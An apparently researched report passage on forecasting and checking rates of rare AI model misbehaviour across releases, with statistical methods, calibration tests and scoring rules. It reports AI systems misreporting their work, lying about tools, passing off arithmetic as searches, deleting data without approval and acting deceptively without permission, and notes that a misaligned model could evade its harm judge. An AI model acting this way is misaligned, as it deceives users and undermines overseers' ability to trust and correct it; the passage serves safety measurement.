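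Engineers who assess safety-critical software have another way to handle an unknown prior, called conservative Bayesian inference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then uses the most pessimistic result from all the priors consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive such worst-case results for the probability that software will run without failure.

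For example, suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a new model can't cause a certain catastrophe, and has no view on how often it would happen if the model can cause it. The model then completes a million test uses without causing it. If we assume the rate that makes the risk highest in each case, the chance of a catastrophe is 2.6 percent over the next million real uses, 7.3 percent over the next 10 million and 9.9 percent over the next billion. When real use greatly exceeds testing, the test barely lowers this worst-case risk below the original 10 percent. The assessor also has to justify her 90 percent confidence with evidence from outside the test.

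### Why earlier models had no cases

A model's record may contain no cases of a harm because the harm is rare. Users may already send the kinds of requests that could trigger it, but not enough of those requests for it to have happened yet. The past requests are then still relevant, and a developer can learn more by replaying more of them or by studying the most dangerous ones closely.

A harm may have no past cases because earlier models lacked the ability to cause it. The rate of a harm is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that one use in 10 million leads to an attempt at a serious cyberattack, and that an old model's attempts succeed once in 1,000 times. In a billion uses, the old model would make about 100 attempts, and the expected number of successes would be 0.1, so there would probably be no successful attacks on record. If a new model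 makes attempts just as often but succeeds half the time, the expected number is 50. A developer can prepare for this by also recording failed attempts, since 100 attempts are enough to estimate how often they occur.

People may also attempt a harmful task more often once they learn that a model is good at it. And when developers give a model new tools, old conversations may contain no situation in which the model could misuse them. Researchers could run a simulation that oversamples the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the resulting bias, but Williams and colleagues warn that this would not be enough if the old conversations do not bring out the new dangers.

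A record can also lack cases of a failure because nobody had thought of it and so nobody had counted it. The rule of three doesn't apply then, because it requires a count of zero and the record has no count for that failure.

### A failure that nobody had named

Calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in its browser tool and presents it as a search, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Before then, a forecaster using OpenAI's categories of misbehavior could not have predicted its rate, because the categories did not include it. It is the only significant new kind of misbehavior that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 series.

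The researchers later found that an automated audit that looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, the behavior was fairly common, and they already knew what there was to find.

The behavior was still hard to forecast after it had been identified. The simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, while the baseline forecast, which reused GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 replies, was too low by a factor of only 3.2. The simulation software was probably the cause, but because the behavior was new, the forecasters also had very few past rates to check the simulation against.

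After GPT-5.4's release, the team also audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. The audit could reliably detect only fairly common failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. Under these assumptions, they calculated with 95 percent confidence that the audit would find every type with a rate above 2.86 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, we would expect 20 cases in the sample and 28,600 in a billion replies. One known behavior, in which the model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested, had a rate of 2.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. A new behavior with that rate would have been too rare for the audit to find reliably.

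A forecaster can also predict that a surprise will occur without predicting what it will be. One of the three releases after GPT-5 brought a significant new kind of misbehavior. With a Jeffreys prior, this implies a 38 percent chance that the next release will do the same, with a 95 percent range for the underlying frequency of 4 to 82 percent. The estimate is crude and treats a harmless browser trick the same as a catastrophe, but it suggests that a developer should plan for new failures with each release.

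Such failures can be more serious than calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a new kind of model after the model misbehaved in ways that existing pre-release tests had not revealed.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous requests

When testing for rare failures on familiar kinds of requests, a developer can learn more from each test than whether the model failed. A model's replies vary, so a request that usually gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each request produces the harmful behavior and use the highest of these probabilities to predict the model's behavior on many more requests.

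Let Q(n) be the probability of failure that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 requests, Q(1,000) is roughly the highest probability observed. The method assumes that the logarithm of Q(n) follows a power law in n, and it fits the curve to the ten most dangerous requests. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁹ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, or by a third, with a tenfold increase in requests. If the pattern continues, Q(10,000) will be 10⁻⁴, Q(100,000) about 1 in 500, and Q(1,000,000) about 1 in 60. A model that looks safe in a test of 1,000 requests could therefore fail fairly often on the worst request in a million.

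Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the requests gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

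The average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts missed by less than one power of ten, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of the true probabilities were so small that such errors made no practical difference. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because this took much less computation than checking every possible harmful answer. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

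Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the research, compares the method to predicting the temperature at the bottom of a lake from measurements near the surface. The comparison also illustrates the method's weakness, since many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real uses requires a factor of a million. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when they discover what works. Because the method tracks a named behavior within one model, it can't reveal an unknown kind of failure or predict how often a future model will show the behavior before that model exists.

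### Estimating the probability of rare answers

The extrapolation requires the probability of a harmful answer to each request, and measuring it by repetition takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

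To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity while it writes. This version gives harmful answers much more often, and they correct for the difference by multiplying each harmful answer by

weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the unsafe version

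The average of these weights over all the samples, counting safe answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 20 percent of the time and the original gives it once in 10,000 times. The weight is 0.0001 divided by 0.2, or 0.0005, and 20 percent of 0.0005 is 1 in 10,000, the correct rate. About 100 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would contain the answer, while 500 samples from the original model would probably contain none.

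In the experiments, the method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the estimates depended heavily on wording, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to a topic as a whole. The researchers had another AI model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One request about spreading hostility toward foreigners had about a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, while a rewritten version had a 19 percent chance.

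Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of the rewritten requests to reliably predict the worst result among the other 70 percent. But all the requests came from one collection, as in the work by Jones and colleagues. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which developers have but outsiders usually don't. The models in the study were small, did not reason before answering and responded to single messages, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

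The automated judge that decides which answers are harmful also limits the method. Its false alarms keep the estimated rate from falling below a certain level, however many samples the developer takes. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways the judge doesn't detect.

Outsiders can estimate the probability of some rare behaviors without access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in stages. It sends a model random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts and repeats the process. The probability of the rare event is the product of the probabilities at each stage. For example, if one prompt in ten passes at each of four stages, the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With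 as few as 200 prompts, the method estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 produced excessively long output.

The method builds its prompts from another model's vocabulary, and a different vocabulary gives different probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their results can be used to compare models but don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use. For the same reason, a developer could not enter these results in a safety record alongside measured rates.

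### Building a catastrophe from its steps

Causal risk models divide a harm into steps and estimate the probability of each one separately. A disaster that has never happened may consist of steps that have each happened before. If it requires four steps, each with a 1 percent chance given that the previous one succeeded, the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 100 million. No one could measure such a small probability directly, but a few hundred trials are enough for a rough estimate of each step. This approach suits harms that become more likely with new abilities, because a developer can update only the estimates for the steps that a new model makes easier.

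Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models of cyberattacks. Each calculates the expected yearly damage from four factors:

damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They further divide the chance of success by the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and then gaining control of more of it. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, discussed their reasons and revised their estimates. A simulation drew values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of total damage.

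Human estimates for one of the nine scenarios took weeks or months, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts and make the estimates for the other eight. AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If three factors are each 55 percent lower, the total is 11 times lower. In some cases, the two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase total damage differed by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates were not always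 consistent either. One expert estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it.

Murray and colleagues warn against reading their results as forecasts of real risk. They publish the numbers mainly so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. The models serve that purpose well, because a reader who doubts the total can identify the factor responsible and look for better evidence about it.

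*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) raises the more basic objection that attackers constantly adapt to new defenses, so models based on past data soon go out of date. The factors also affect each other. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and companies that lose money will improve their defenses. A model that estimates each factor separately can miss both effects.

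The calculated risk can also be too low if the steps share a common cause. In the four-step example, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single fault, such as a stolen administrator password, lets an attacker complete all the steps. The true risk is then at least 1 in 10,000, about 10,000 times the calculated figure. Experts who estimate each step under normal conditions would miss this shared fault.

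When a calculated risk is very small, the chance that the calculation is wrong often matters more. Suppose a causal model gives a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model omits an important route to catastrophe, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in a million. To reduce that figure, a developer would have to look for omitted routes, because more precise estimates of the known steps would hardly change it.

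## Checking whether the forecasts are calibrated

A developer can check a forecast of a common misbehavior within weeks of a release by measuring the new model's rate of that misbehavior and comparing it with the announced range. One comparison shows how far off the forecast was, but checking whether the stated probabilities are right requires a scoring method and a long series of releases. The calculations in this section are ours unless we name a source.

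### Why a single number cannot be calibrated

Deployment simulation predicted 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 39.0, about 1.6 times as high. That error is unremarkable if the forecasters expected to be within a factor of 2 most of the time, but they were badly overconfident if they expected to be within 10 percent. A point forecast doesn't include an expected margin of error, so its error can be used to measure accuracy but not calibration.

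Hardly any forecast, even a good one, would pass a test of whether the true rate exactly equals the forecast. With a sample of 700,000 replies, a forecast fails this test whenever it is more than about 12 percent away from the measured rate. The forecast of 25.1 for GPT-5.4 fails it. If the true rate were exactly 25.1, 95 percent of samples of that size would contain between 150 and 202 hateful replies, and GPT-5.4's sample contained about 273.

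A developer can make its point forecasts testable by giving each one a range based on the size of past misses. OpenAI reports a median miss of a factor of 1.5. If the misses followed a normal distribution on the natural-log scale, their standard deviation would be 0.60, and a forecast of 20 per 100,000 would have a 95% range from about 6 to 65. But the normal distribution is a poor choice here, because under it a miss as large as the factor of 21 for calculator hacking would occur less than once in two million forecasts, and it occurred among only 60.

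### Coverage and the probability integral transform

The simplest test of a range is to count how often it contains the outcome. All eight of GPT-5.4's measured rates in the content categories fell inside the 95% ranges of our pooled forecast, which uses one spread for every category. The 80% ranges, which extend a factor of 1.9 each way, contained six of the eight. The rate for hate was slightly above its range, at 39.0 against an upper end of 38.2. The rate for sexual content involving minors was further above, at 12.3 against 10.5.

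Coverage is easy to understand, but forecasters can game it. A forecaster who knows nothing could get 95 percent coverage by giving a range of zero to 100,000 for 19 out of 20 categories and a range so narrow that it is almost certain to miss for the last. A near miss also lowers coverage as much as a large one.

The probability integral transform (PIT) uses more of the information. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome:

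u = F(y)

Here y is the outcome and F is the cumulative distribution of the forecast. For hate, the pooled forecast gave a 91 percent probability to rates of 39.0 or less, so u is 0.91. The much wider forecast based on hate alone gives 0.78. Across many calibrated forecasts, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. They pile up near both ends when the forecast ranges are too narrow and cluster in the middle when the ranges are too wide. A pile at one end means the forecasts are biased.

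For GPT-5.4, the eight values are 0.11, 0.17, 0.23, 0.68, 0.74, 0.82, 0.91 and 0.94. Only two lie in the middle half, between 0.25 and 0.75, where we would expect four. This is weak evidence that the pooled ranges are slightly too narrow, because even a perfectly calibrated method would put two or fewer values there about 14 percent of the time if the categories were independent.

The check should account for sampling error in the measured rate when a category is rare. GPT-5.4's self-harm rate is based on about 26 events, which gives it a relative error of 20 percent, so the standard deviation used for the check should be √(0.49² + 0.20²), or 0.53, instead of 0.49. The change is negligible for hate, which had 273 events.

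### Proper scores

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once we know the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. A good score requires calibration, but narrower forecasts also score better when the evidence justifies them, so we can use the scores to compare two methods that both have the right coverage.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20 percent chance that a model will exceed some limit. If she says 20 percent, her expected score is 0.50. It worsens to 0.64 if she says 5 percent to reassure her employer, and to 0.69 if she says 50 percent to be safe.

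For a continuous quantity such as a log rate, the log score uses the probability density at the outcome instead of the probability. On GPT-5.4's hate rate, the pooled forecast has a log score of 1.18, and the forecast based on hate alone has a score of 1.26. A forecast that assumed all models share a single rate, with a 95% interval from 18.9 to 26.6, would have scored about 19. Such a large penalty helps discourage overconfidence, but it also means that one surprising outcome can largely determine the average score.

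The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is gentler. It measures the gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to log rates of 3 and 4, and the outcome is 4. Between 3 and 4, F is 0.5 and the term is 0, so the score is 0.5² × 1, or 0.25. A point forecast of 3.5 would score 0.5, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. This means we can compare point forecasts and full distributions on the same scale. For hate, a point forecast at the average of the earlier models scores 0.68, the pooled forecast 0.44 and the forecast from hate alone 0.42. The forecast from hate alone does slightly better than the pooled forecast on the CRPS but worse on the log score, so a single outcome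 is not enough to choose between them.

Williams and colleagues used a third rule, the binomial negative log-likelihood, because their usual measure, the factor by which a forecast misses, does not lend itself well to statistical tests. For a forecast rate p and K events in N replies, the score per reply is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

For hate, the simulation's forecast of 25.1 per 100,000 replies scored 6.0 points better than the previous model's rate of 17.9. This scoring rule is proper for the rate itself, but it gives common misbehavior far more weight than rare misbehavior. For remarks about being tested, the simulation was off by a factor of only 1.2 and the previous rate by a factor of 4.7, yet the simulation gained less than 5 points. For invented facts, where the simulation was off by a factor of 2.5 and the previous rate by 1.2, it lost almost 100 points. A developer that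 worries mainly about rare, serious misbehavior should choose a score that invented facts don't dominate, such as the CRPS of the log rate.

The binomial score also uses only one rate per category, so forecasters get no credit for accurately stating their uncertainty about that rate. To score a predictive distribution against a count, we average the binomial probability of that count over all the rates in the distribution and take the negative logarithm.

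The table shows scores for three forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates in the eight content categories. The last forecast follows the random walk, so it centers on GPT-5.2's rate and uses the typical past step between neighboring models, which is 0.61 in log units.

| Forecast | Inside 95% range | Inside 80% range | Average log score | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three models, separate spread for each category | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1.18 | 0.33 |
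| Average of three models, pooled spread | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2's rate, typical past step | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Pooling improves the log score mostly because of the self-harm category, where the separate forecast was far too narrow. The random walk has the best scores, but it is only modestly better than the pooled forecast. Its total log score over the eight categories is 1.2 better, so if we treat the categories as independent, it assigned the combined outcome about 3.3 times the probability density.

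### Forecasting each release from earlier ones

A back-test applies a forecasting method to past releases whose outcomes we know. It is fair only if each forecast uses data only from models released before the one being forecast. If we fitted the spread to all four OpenAI models and then checked whether GPT-5.4 fell within the resulting range, the range would already depend on GPT-5.4's outcome.

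The record allows two such tests of the pooled method. The forecast for GPT-5.2 could draw only on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Their rates give a pooled spread of 0.53, and with so little data the 95% range extends a factor of 4.5 above and below the forecast.

| Model forecast | Earlier models used | Inside 50% range | Inside 80% range | Inside 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
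| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Both | | 9 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Expected if calibrated | | 8 of 16 | 12.8 of 16 | 15.2 of 16 |

The totals across the two releases are close to what a calibrated method would produce, but the ranges looked too wide for GPT-5.2 and slightly too narrow for GPT-5.4. We also knew the outcomes when we chose to pool the categories, so this back-test is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand.

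As a harder test, we applied the method to other kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues track nine forms of misalignment, such as lying about tools, and list exact rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. One earlier model is not enough to estimate a spread, so we used the random walk with the step of 0.61 from the content categories. The 95% range extends a factor of 3.6 above and below the forecast, and the 80% range a factor of 2.3.

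| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Factor of change | Inside 80% range | Inside 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Misrepresents finished work | 256.0 | 259.1 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Invents facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Claims to work in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 | 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
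| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 | 2.6 | No | Yes |
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | 3.2 | No | Yes |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | 3.2 | No | Yes |
| Remarks on being tested | 10.3 | 2.2 | 4.7 | No | No |

Eight of the nine rates fell inside the 95% range, which is about right, but only five fell inside the 80% range, where we would expect about seven. The typical step (root mean square) was 0.85 in log units, compared with 0.40 for the eight content categories over the same release. If the categories were independent and both groups had the same true spread, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about 5% of the time, so a single spread probably does not fit both groups.

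In the misalignment group, three rates hardly moved and four changed by a factor of more than 2.5, which suggests that the steps have a heavier-tailed distribution than those in the content categories. This is plausible because changes in training or in a product's tools can start or stop a behavior like calculator hacking, while demand for sexual content is steadier. A developer could use 0.85 as the step for the next release, but could not then count GPT-5.4 as a successful test of the wider ranges, because 0.85 was calculated from GPT-5.4's own rates.

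Williams and colleagues track three more content categories: extremism, emotional reliance and mental health. With the same method, the rate for emotional reliance falls outside its 80% range, and the rate for extremism falls outside both its 80% and 95% ranges. Across all 20 categories, 18 rates fall within their 95% ranges and 14 fall within their 80% ranges.

### Twenty categories are not twenty trials

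Those counts overstate the size of the test, because all 20 rates come from one release. The categories share the same training run, two weeks of traffic, system prompt and grader. In the pooled forecast, the five categories with rates above their central forecasts all concern what the model writes, such as sexual, hateful or graphic content, while the three with rates below their central forecasts all concern help with harmful acts. One change in how GPT-5.4 handled each kind of request could have produced most of that pattern.

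To see what this does to the evidence, suppose a method's 95% ranges really cover only 80 percent of outcomes. With eight independent categories, all eight would fall inside 17 percent of the time. If the categories always hit or missed together, it would happen 80 percent of the time, exactly as often as for a single category. For cases in between, a standard approximation for the number of independent trials that k categories are worth is

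k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between hits in two categories. If ρ is 0.3, eight categories are worth 2.6 trials. Going from eight to 20 raises this only to 3.0, and no number of categories can raise it above 3.3.

The same problem affects the tests that Williams and colleagues registered. For each category, they took the difference in score between the simulation and its competitor. They then reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average was at least as favorable to the simulation as the average they observed. The nine categories shared with the difficult prompts give 512 combinations, and 24 of them qualified, which gives the p-value of 0.047. This procedure treats the signs as independent. If one fault in the replay software moved several categories together, the p-value is probably too small.

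### How many releases a test needs

If we treat each release as one trial, we can calculate how well the number of hits distinguishes a well-calibrated method from an overconfident one. The table assumes that both methods give 95% ranges.

| Result the developer requires | Chance if true coverage is 95% | Chance if true coverage is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 releases inside | 86% | 51% |
| 10 of 10 | 60% | 11% |
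| At least 19 of 20 | 74% | 7% |
| At least 24 of 27 | 96% | 18% |

Three successes out of three are barely evidence. Ten out of ten would be fairly good evidence, but a sound method would fall short of that 40 percent of the time. A developer needs 27 releases to have at least an 80 percent chance of catching the overconfident method and no more than a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting the sound one. That takes about five years at the pace of the GPT-5 series. Telling 95 percent coverage from 90 percent takes more than 150 releases.

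These numbers are why medical statisticians test their intervals on thousands of simulated meta-analyses. AI developers can run simulations too, but a simulation only shows that a method works when its assumptions hold. Developers need data from real releases to check whether those assumptions hold for AI models.

A calibration test needs fewer releases if it uses the size of each error instead of only counting hits. If the log errors are normally distributed, a test based on their squares needs 17 releases instead of 27 to detect the same overconfidence. Testing 80% or 50% ranges also helps, because even a sound method misses those more often, so a count of misses becomes informative sooner. Several companies could pool their results if they published forecasts in the same form, although a worldwide event that changed what people ask chatbots would affect all of them at once.

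Choosing among methods makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tries ten methods on the same ten releases, and each method truly covers 80 percent of outcomes. If their misses were unrelated, there would be a 68 percent chance that at least one method had a perfect record. In practice the misses would overlap because the releases are the same, which lowers that chance, but the developer still has to test the chosen method on models that weren't used to choose it.

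### Registering forecasts and keeping the grader fixed

Registration prevents a forecaster from quietly changing the rules after seeing the result. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in advance, along with their categories, the measurement window (days 7 to 21 after release), their hypotheses and the statistical tests. Their April update changed only the point predictions.

A registered forecast should also include the full predictive distribution, or at least its 50%, 80% and 95% ranges, and it must state exactly what it predicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts the model's behavior by itself and says violation rates should be lower in the real product, where other safeguards also operate. Someone who compared that forecast with the rate after filtering would find an error unrelated to the forecaster's skill.

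Changing how a rate is measured can also prevent a fair check of the forecast, as happened with GPT-5.5. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 of the model's replies would violate its harassment policy. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its simulation software too much to compare the forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's actual rates. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such comparisons possible in future.

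In the July document, the forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol is 8.6 per 100,000, compared with an earlier figure of 56 for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new software, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the new measurement. A developer that entered both numbers in one safety record would mistake this change in measurement for a large improvement in safety.

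Developers need to improve their graders, but they can still score old forecasts by running the old grader alongside the new one for at least one release. If they still have the earlier replies, they can also regrade them with the new grader and recompute the record.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked its software in a different way, by having GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations again and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. The median gap was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Part of any such gap is due to chance. If the true rates were identical and each sample had 30 events, the measured rates would be within a factor of 1.5 of each other about 90 percent of the time. OpenAI found that most of the gaps for disallowed content were compatible with chance, while several for misalignment were not. This method is good for finding faults in a simulation,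 but it uses conversations from the deployment it is trying to reproduce, so it doesn't test the effect of changes in users' requests, which a real forecast has to account for.

OpenAI reported one comparison of a forecast with later behavior. Its simulation of coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company, it found increases of similar size. The simulation correctly predicted an increase, but a single result without a stated range can't show whether the forecasts are calibrated.

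The forecast for GPT-6 Astra would be easy to make testable. In simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53 percent fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 30 to 69 percent for that reduction, and allowing for simulation error would widen it. To score the forecast, OpenAI would have to apply the same monitor to Astra's real use, but monitors change too. OpenAI raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks from 6 to 11 for Astra and describes the severity levels as only similar to those in earlier documents.

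### Who makes the forecast, and what the penalties reward

A developer can run shorter tests of forecasting skill without waiting for a release. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes prediction evaluations, in which a developer sees the results of some tests and predicts the results of others that it is not allowed to run, and a judge grades the predictions. A regulator could ask for more testing before release if the developer did little better than guessing. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The previous-rate baseline serves the same purpose for misbehavior rates, because a forecaster who can't beat it has not shown any special insight into the new model.

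Such exercises can produce dozens of outcomes from one model, so they are much faster than waiting for releases. However, the outcomes all share that model's peculiarities, and the exercises test whether the developer can use some test results to predict others. Real use may differ from both sets of tests.

Chan also considers whether a regulator should punish underestimates of danger more than overestimates, since underestimates can do more harm, but warns that developers would respond by overestimating. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the error in the log rate, and an underestimate is penalized three times as heavily as an equal overestimate. A forecaster would then minimize its expected penalty by announcing the 75th percentile of its distribution instead of the median. For hate, a forecaster who believed our pooled distribution would announce 27.8 per 100,000 instead of 19.8. To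 counter this, Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind a prediction, or penalizing developers that repeatedly overestimate. We think a simpler remedy is to score the whole distribution with a proper scoring rule and apply the caution in the release decision, for example by refusing release when the forecast chance of exceeding a limit is above 5 percent.

### Outcomes that a release decision removes

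Some forecasts can't be checked against an outcome because the developer withholds the model. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model in October but dropped the plan in late September. In internal tests, the model had acted deceptively, gone ahead without users' permission and inaccurately reported what it had done.

Blocking risky models makes forecasts look better than they are, because the models missing from the record are mostly those with high rates. In the earlier example, candidates' true log rates have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the developer blocks every candidate above twice the median. If a forecaster believed the standard deviation was only 0.5, her 80% ranges would contain 64% of all candidates but 76% of the released ones. The 76% is too close to 80% for her to detect the error from any realistic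 number of releases. She would keep understating the chance that the next candidate is dangerous, and the developer needs an accurate estimate of that chance to decide how thoroughly to test.

A developer can include blocked models even without an exact rate for them. If its tests show convincingly that a candidate would have exceeded a limit, the developer can calculate the log score from the forecast probability of exceeding that limit. A forecast probability of 4 percent would score 3.2, and one of 20 percent would score 1.6. These scores depend on the tests being right about the candidate, so the developer should report the average score with and without the blocked models.

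If a developer sees a high forecast and retrains the model before releasing it, the released version may have a low rate of unsafe behavior. The forecast then looks like a false alarm, even though it was about the model before retraining. To keep the record accurate, the developer has to register a new forecast for the retrained model, mark the old one as having no outcome, and record why.
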